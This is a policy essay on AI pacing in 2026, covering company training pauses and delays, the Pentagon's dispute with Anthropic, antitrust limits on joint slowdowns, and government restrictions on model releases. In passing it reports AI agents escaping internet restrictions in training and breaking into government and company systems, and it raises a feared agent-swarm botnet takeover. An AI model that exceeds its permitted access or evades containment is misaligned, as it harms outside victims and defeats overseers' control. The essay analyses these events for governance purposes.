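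OpenAI's second pause came in September and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that an agent in a training exercise had used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, and that agents had got into government websites without permission. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused "at a real competitive cost" and without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. They gave no figure. Webtekno reports that it is unclear whether the pause has ended, though OpenAI released new models in November.

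These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for weeks and remain a leader. They are weaker evidence that companies will hold back by choice. OpenAI had just found its agents attacking outsiders. If it had continued without changes and the attacks had recurred, it would have faced angry customers and perhaps lawsuits, much like a carmaker that kept its production line running after finding faulty brakes.

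### What Anthropic did in November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if its safety work has not gone far enough by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures, of which the delay is the largest, as first steps towards the laws he proposes.

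Anthropic is using its six-week training delay mainly for security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to this work and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is also replacing some outside software with its own and reviewing its training data. Smaller research projects continue. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it can detect misuse better. Amodei says setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, have led to "costly delays".

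Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants to keep AI from building its successors faster than people can study them.

The company loses little progress during the 14-day wait as long as each new model is only slightly better at research than the last. If the new model makes research 10% faster, the company loses about a day and a half of progress by going two weeks without it. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company loses two weeks' work at the old speed. The lost progress therefore grows with the danger that the wait is meant to reduce, so Anthropic's willingness to keep to the wait now is weak evidence that it would do so later.

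Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also about a fifth of the average American lead over China. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November and led the Intelligence Index, so it chose a time when a delay would hurt it relatively little.

Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a report by the Bulgarian news site Actualno that cites CNBC. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen far below their first-day peak, so the rise is weak evidence about what the delay will cost. Nolan notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the company made the announcement under mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, who were once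 its closest allies. Some of the measures may be a response to that criticism.

### What the country could gain

Anthropic is building restricted computing systems that should make its weights harder to steal. Suppose six weeks of this work lowers the chance of a theft in the model's first year from 10% to 5%. A Chinese developer that stole the weights would erase the whole seven-month lead in that model, so the work saves an expected 0.35 months of lead, or about eleven days. If Anthropic were the only American company at the frontier, those eleven days would not make up for a six-week delay. But OpenAI and Google are close behind it, so the delay shortens the American lead very little, and nearly all of the eleven days are a net gain. The calculation leaves out any harm a thief might do with the model.

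When one company takes precautions against accidents, its rivals benefit too. If one developer's agents shut down a hospital, the government might restrict all frontier models, much as it made Anthropic switch off two of them in June. Rivals don't help pay for the precautions that lower this risk, which is a reason to expect companies that act alone to take too few.

An accident could also drive away foreign customers. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that OpenAI's models compromised systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments. However, KTVU quotes Transluce, the laboratory that reported attempts on a Canadian government website, as saying that it did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Even so, such reports give a Canadian ministry reason to hesitate before letting American AI agents access its files. A careful supplier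 could plausibly win such customers, but nobody has shown that foreign governments choose their models this way, and many may worry more about the US government switching a model off.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the department designated it a supply chain risk. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive this label.

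The government's argument is partly about who should be in charge. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's executives, answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. The department also worried that Claude might fail a commander mid-operation. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), written from a conservative point of view, describes evidence from the court record that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. None of these requests obviously involved mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, the two stated exceptions, so the department had some reason to expect other refusals.

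Anthropic replied that current models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that large-scale AI surveillance threatens Americans' privacy. It also objected to the punishment, and its side argued in court that the department can choose not to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the department's needs. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports this argument and the company's warning that any federal contractor whose views the government dislikes could be punished next.

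The courts split because the department had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered the designation made under a law that defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary who might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. In March she temporarily blocked that designation and called the department's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August she ruled it unlawful, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and could not state a basis for expecting sabotage.

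On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the department under the other law, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the case depended on the company's actions, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor that is open about the restrictions it enforces, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

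The ruling lets the department remove Claude and forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's products on department work. It doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. The judges interpreted two statutes and did not decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

The dispute also shows that one company can't block a military use of AI by refusing it unless its closest rivals refuse too. Anthropic could withhold its own model, but it couldn't stop the department from finding another supplier. Switching was inconvenient, but OpenAI's and Google's models were nearly as good. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June that it had completed about two-thirds of the move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reports.

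The department's victory may discourage restraint. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and the majority treated the restrictions it admits to building into Claude as support for the designation. Another company might conclude that it is safer to accept every lawful use, or to say less about what its model will refuse. Saying less would be worse for commanders, who would discover the limits only when the model refused a request.

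### Do rivals copy a careful company?

Amodei thinks restraint can spread, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When researchers join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. This is his own account, and thezvi worries in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may name a practice just to show they fit in at Anthropic.

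Some outside evidence suggests that AI companies copy each other's safety commitments. Anthropic published its first safety policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI was probably already working on its own version, but the similarities are clear. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. According to thezvi, neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

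PYMNTS reported in November that OpenAI had also started to limit a cyber model, months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or the two companies may have reacted the same way to the same danger.

Disclosure of accidents has spread less evenly. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported its own incidents nine days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Meta reported one on 5 August. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May, but KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

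Most of these practices are a small burden on a company. An evaluator takes up staff time, and disclosure is embarrassing for a week or two, but neither gives a rival several months' advantage. I expect the six-week training delay to be a much better test, but it is too recent for anyone to have copied. OpenAI published a statement within hours of Amodei's essay, calling for shared standards so that careful companies don't lose ground. The company pointed to its own September pause but announced no new one.

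Companies can copy loopholes too. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its promise depend on what competitors do. Amodei accepts that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, which also gives Anthropic a convenient reason to keep up with its rivals. thezvi objects that by keeping up, Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and considers even the best current safety practice badly inadequate.

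### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was using fear to pursue a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to its own advantage, and that start-ups would suffer. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that leading developers can afford large legal teams and that rules written for them would let them keep new competitors out. He also complained that Amodei said much about controlling AI but didn't address how to control the officials who would regulate it.

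The technology writer Daniel Jeffries compares the leading developers to the East India Company, the British trading firm that came to rule much of India. In a post reproduced in liberalandlovingit's *A 21st Century East India Company*, he recalls that in the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption because terrorists might use it. The restrictions weakened American products, and online commerce flourished after they were lifted. He thinks companies now use terms like "responsible access" to justify similar gatekeeping. The encryption comparison is a fair warning about exaggerated fears, but encryption mostly protects its users, whereas the models in question have already broken into other companies' computers without anyone asking them to.

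Max von Thun, Europe director of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, makes a more moderate criticism. He told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety, but that those views also serve their companies' commercial interests. The companies spend enormous sums, have few lasting advantages over competitors and face cheaper open-weight models. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open models were just over four months behind. Von Thun doesn't want governments to let the companies "form a safety cartel" and decide among themselves which risks are acceptable and who may compete. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, calls the timing of the demands for pacing "very suspicious", though she too thinks the companies are genuinely worried.

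Amodei acknowledged the accusation of capture in his first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". In a 2025 reply to Sacks, he pointed out that Anthropic had supported an exemption from California's AI safety law for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption answers the claim about small start-ups fairly well, but is a weaker answer for a fast-growing company that would have to meet the rules just as it began to threaten the leaders.

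The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Anthropic's actions much better than others. Companies capture regulators to burden their rivals, but a delay in its own training burdens Anthropic. Anthropic also lost government business by refusing the Defense Department's terms, although Atlas Daily, citing Axios, reports that its app went to the top of Apple's download chart afterwards. Export controls and action against distillation fit the charge better, because they mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But a rule that helps Anthropic can still be a good rule, so a legislator has to examine what it would achieve as well as who asked for it.

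Von Thun also wants competition rules that would stop AI companies from locking customers into their products as agents become part of everyday work. These rules would make it easier for customers to leave Anthropic and OpenAI. We would learn more about the two companies' motives from whether they support these rules than from their support for safety rules that their largest competitors would also have to follow.

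## What happens if the leading companies slow down together?

When several companies slow down together, most of the harm falls on the country. In the earlier example, a six-month delay by one of three equal companies left the American lead at seven months. If all three delay by six months, none of them loses customers to the others, but the lead falls to one month unless Chinese developers slow down too.

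Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast.

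His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of the second step. A model that reached a certain success rate at breaking into software would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Companies could also agree to limit their training compute or their use of AI to improve AI.

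According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies acting without China can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which could otherwise pull ahead. He also thinks that giving researchers even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. American companies lead by about seven months, so they can't slow down by a year or more and stay within his limit.

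He therefore wants to widen the lead as well. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he proposes tighter controls on chips, an end to Chinese use of data centres abroad, and better protection of model weights. Anthropic claimed in May that such policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about the time he asks for. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* argues that there is an unresolved tension in asking America to slow down and pull further ahead at once. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than pacing slows America, but the controls also give China less reason to cooperate.

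The limit is also hard to apply, because estimates of the lead can be off by several months and, as Bauschard points out, depend on which capabilities one compares. Companies that slowed down by seven months might find out only afterwards that this was too much.

### Supporters and opponents

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, expressed support on the day the essay appeared. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* notes that the executives who favour a slowdown don't all agree on how to achieve one.

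President Trump rejected the idea. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that only China was happy about such fears. Chinese state media were also critical. China Daily compared the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused America of trying to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance. The accusation was partly fair, since Amodei openly wants to widen the American lead.

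### Does a slowdown protect whoever is ahead?

Smaller developers fear that a slowdown would entrench the current market leaders. David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. He expects that if the whole industry froze development, whoever had the strongest model at that point would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said a blanket slowdown agreed in private would "lock in the advantage" of the companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. The search company Perplexity urged skepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that locked-out rivals would have to sell to an incumbent or close, WKAR reports.

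Whether they are right depends on which developers have to slow down. If every developer stops, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind. If only the leaders slow to half speed, they make six months of progress in a year while the institute makes 12, so it catches up. This might take longer in practice, because followers learn from the leaders' models. A smaller company therefore has good reason to oppose a blanket freeze, but it might gain from a limit that applies only to the most capable models.

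A joint limit on compute could make room for more companies. If it halved what each company must spend to stay at the frontier, the same industry revenue could support twice as many companies. However, slower progress might reduce what customers are willing to pay.

Il Foglio objects instead to what economists call raising rivals' costs. Anthropic volunteers to have embedded evaluators and asks governments to require them of its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Few start-ups could afford $200 million a year, so requiring evaluation on this scale from every developer would indeed entrench the largest ones.

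The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. METR, a research organisation Amodei named as a possible evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But it receives some from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties are a good reason not to let developers choose their own evaluators, though they don't show that METR would be lenient.

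### Limits on compute and automated research

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis concludes that an American slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind another rider, who takes most of the wind. In AI, it covers all the ways a follower gains from being behind, including distillation, published ideas and stolen secrets. Followers can also wait for training data to get cheaper. American developers pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which sellers often offer to others for much less a few months later.

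ChinaTalk's first scenario is a limit on research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. Suppose American developers halve their training compute. By the Institute for Progress's (IFP) estimate, they would lose one of their four doublings over Chinese developers, or about 3.25 months. The remaining three doublings are worth 9.75 months. If distillation still recovers 6.5 months for China, the American lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.25.

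However, a follower has less to gain from a closer leader. If distillation always recovered half of the lead that compute produces, as it does now, the halving would shorten the US lead by only about 1.6 months.

| American compute compared with Chinese | Lead if distillation always recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation always recovers half |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
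| 8 times | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | none | 3.25 months |

The United States could probably halve its training compute once and stay ahead. A fixed ceiling on American compute would be more dangerous, because China's compute would keep growing. If China's compute doubled every year, the United States would lose up to another 3.25 months of its lead annually. The result also depends on export controls, since China could catch up during a pause in American compute growth if it could buy or rent enough chips.

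Another estimate leaves much less room to slow down. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one for the whole country, but at only about 3.5 to one for a leading American company against its Chinese counterpart. By IFP's method, a 3.5-fold advantage gives a lead of less than six months even without distillation, and halving the advantage would reduce the lead to less than three months.

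Parrack is still optimistic, because he thinks compute increasingly makes research faster. He estimates that if two companies have equally good models, one with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. With half that advantage, the American company would have 1.75 times as much compute and, if the same rule holds, do research about 1.3 times as fast. So it could give up part of its lead to work on safety and still expect to pull ahead again.

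He also thinks a slower pace might reduce overall progress only slightly, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI has had to halt training and cancel a release, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. But a developer would avoid these delays only if it used the slowdown to fix the faults that cause such accidents.

A limit on automated research could reverse the result. If Chinese developers used AI to double their research speed while American companies kept to the old speed, China would gain a month of progress every month and close a seven-month lead in seven months. Chinese developers would first need models good enough to do the research, so the danger might not appear until some time after the limit began. By then it might be hard to tell from outside how fast their research was moving.

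### Longer holds before release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before selling it. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because capabilities grow just as fast. The advantage of the longer testing is that Chinese developers can't query a model while only the company can use it.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January, and Chinese developers would normally match it after 6.5 months but would need 13 months on their own. If the American company withholds the model until July, the effect depends on whether Chinese developers need access to it.

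| | No hold | Six-month hold, copying requires access | Six-month hold, copying doesn't require access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead counted from when the model is finished | 6.5 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Lead counted from its release | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |

The middle column is the best case for the United States. Chinese developers can't start copying until July, so they match the model the following January or February. American customers get each model later, but they stay as far ahead of Chinese customers as before. The last column is the worst case. Chinese developers make the same progress using older models, published research and stolen secrets, so American customers get the model only about two weeks before a Chinese equivalent appears.

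ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same and perhaps widen. It adds that companies could combine the two scenarios, halved compute and a six-month hold. In the best case, this would leave a lead of just over nine months, counted from when the model is finished.

A hold would help less if developers could stop distillation without one. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at extracting a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. But a model that writes software on a customer's computer has to show which files it changes and which tests it runs. Chinese developers can collect records of these actions, check that the code works and train on them. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba's campaign of 151 million exchanges was aimed at software engineering and other long tasks. A hold would therefore still protect the visible actions that the new defences leave exposed.

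A hold also works only as well as the company's security. If spies steal the weights in February and the company releases the model in July, China has it five months before American customers do. A hold also doesn't protect the public from what a model does inside the company. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running a model that OpenAI had not released.

### When does antitrust law forbid a joint slowdown?

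Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts apply it only to agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each decide independently to slow down, that is parallel conduct and doesn't violate section 1, even if they watch one another and act in the same week. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that point to an actual agreement. The agreement doesn't have to be written or secret.

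Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including those to fix prices or restrict output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal. A court would take a more favorable view of companies that jointly fund safety research but each set their own timetable.

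A safety defence is unlikely to succeed under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had selected an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and the law made no general exception for dangerous goods and services. Competitors may argue that a rule makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is harmful.

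The decision is a problem for Amodei's second step, because he argues that unchecked competition makes AI more dangerous. A common safety test might survive a legal challenge if it helped customers compare models and each company still decided when to release its own. An agreement to train more slowly would be much harder to defend.

Companies have more freedom when they ask the government to act. Since a 1961 case about railroads, the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would harm their rivals. But they may not restrain trade themselves to pressure the government. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. So Anthropic and OpenAI can together ask Congress to limit how fast companies develop AI, but they can't agree to stop training until Congress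 passes such a law.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they say the companies made their subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow down. Much like the 1978 decision, their complaint says competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

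The plaintiffs rely mainly on the chief executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they trace the coordination to the July letter from employees of the leading developers. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) adds that they also don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

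Much of this evidence looks weak. The July letter called on the government to act, so it resembles the lobbying that the law protects. Musk endorsed an opinion when he said "Dario is right", but he didn't promise to do anything. Altman did make a promise, but it was about evaluators, and he welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements. In November, all three leading developers released new flagship models within ten days. An agreement can be illegal even if the companies break it, but the subscribers also have to show that it harmed them.

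Private talks between the companies could give the plaintiffs better evidence. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, says the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a broad agreement to slow down. If the companies' messages showed that they had also discussed training schedules or release dates, the plaintiffs' case would be much stronger.

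The lawsuit was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the case and move its part to arbitration, a private alternative to court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The lawsuit was still a proposed class action, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent anyone else.

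### The proposed waiver

Amodei foresaw the legal problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as covering discussions about jointly limiting the pace of development, which would be a much larger exception. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

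Antitrust officials were mostly skeptical. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports these views and an offer from Stanley Woodward, who headed the antitrust division in September 2026, to meet any developer with a specific concern.

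The officials are probably right about sharing information. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could exchange technical details of cyberattacks without much antitrust risk, and a warning about a misbehaving model is similar. But that statement doesn't cover agreements on training or release dates. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. New guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind a court or stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers, so a reliable exemption would have to come from Congress.

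Congress was considering a narrow proposal from senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, to let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. By mid-September it had become part of the annual defence bill, Asianet Newsable reports. The proposal would not permit companies to agree to slow down.

Republican senator Josh Hawley opposes an antitrust waiver for the AI companies. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* says that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies question whether it would strengthen the largest developers. This is a serious objection to a waiver that lets the companies write the limits themselves, but a much weaker one to an exemption for reporting accidents, particularly if small developers could take part.

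### An agreement with China

A verified agreement with China would remove Amodei's limit, because the United States could then slow down without losing its lead. He describes four levels of cooperation. The first would ban certain dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons. The second would involve tests for severe risks and a global standards body, the third a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the fourth a broad slowdown or pause. Amodei wrote that an agreement needs "ironclad verifiability" unless it is so limited that cheating would not be "militarily existential".

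How much a country could gain by cheating depends on how soon inspectors catch it. Suppose America leads China by seven months and both agree to develop AI at half speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. If inspectors notice after six months, China has made six months' progress and America three, so America's lead has shrunk to four months. If they take 14 months, the lead is gone. A country that is ahead can therefore accept some uncertainty, as long as inspectors find violations within months.

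It may be hard to find them that quickly. Amodei compares a speed limit to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It suggests a better comparison is the 1963 test ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Inspectors could count chips more easily than measure a rate of self-improvement, but the essay concedes that companies may find ways around limits on inputs such as chips.

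Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants to go further and has proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people stay in control. Trump's public statements make this unlikely, but Axios reported that after he met Xi Jinping in September, the two countries agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". IFP recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Both countries could begin this work without slowing down.

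Whether China would accept limits also depends on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. The New Indian Express describes a mathematical model of a two-country race, built by researchers from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. This outcome disappears when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper therefore criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing accident data with Beijing. Chip controls can still protect America if China refuses to slow down, but detailed evidence of accidents might give China a reason of its own to agree.

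## What could governments do about control of the most capable models?

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two companies' frontier models within two weeks, although Congress had passed no law about releasing AI models. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that told federal agencies to set up a voluntary process. Under it, developers could show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before its general release, Fortune (2026) reports. The order also ruled out any mandatory federal licence or clearance for releases, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

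Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everybody to make sure it complied. Officials were worried about ways of getting round the models' safeguards, while Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

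The letter relied on export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export to that person's home country. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department often sends private letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

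Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had stretched a law about transferring technology to cover using a model. A user receives answers but not the weights, so a court might not count using a model as a transfer. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not have to.

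On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before a release. OpenAI began with 20 partners, and Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). Both OpenAI and the White House described the arrangement as voluntary. But the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

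According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the Commerce Department withdrew its letter on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. OpenAI announced general access to GPT-5.6 for 9 July. The restrictions therefore lasted 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI. They shortened Chinese developers' lag behind the models Americans could buy by at most that much time, and their lag in capability by less, because OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.6 in its own research.

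Critics thought the government was slowing down American companies while leaving Chinese ones alone. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish", because investors would pay less for companies whose best products the government could delay. Axios also reported that Chinese models had matched the best American ones in cybersecurity in two security evaluations. If so, the restrictions would have achieved little. However, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the American frontier models in an official test in July.

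Supporters thought models with these abilities had become the government's business. Even Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law, according to Defensemirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Government approval of releases

Dario Amodei had proposed such a process that same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of these dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. OpenAI also wants compulsory evaluations but doesn't want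 regulators to decide whether a model may be released, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026).

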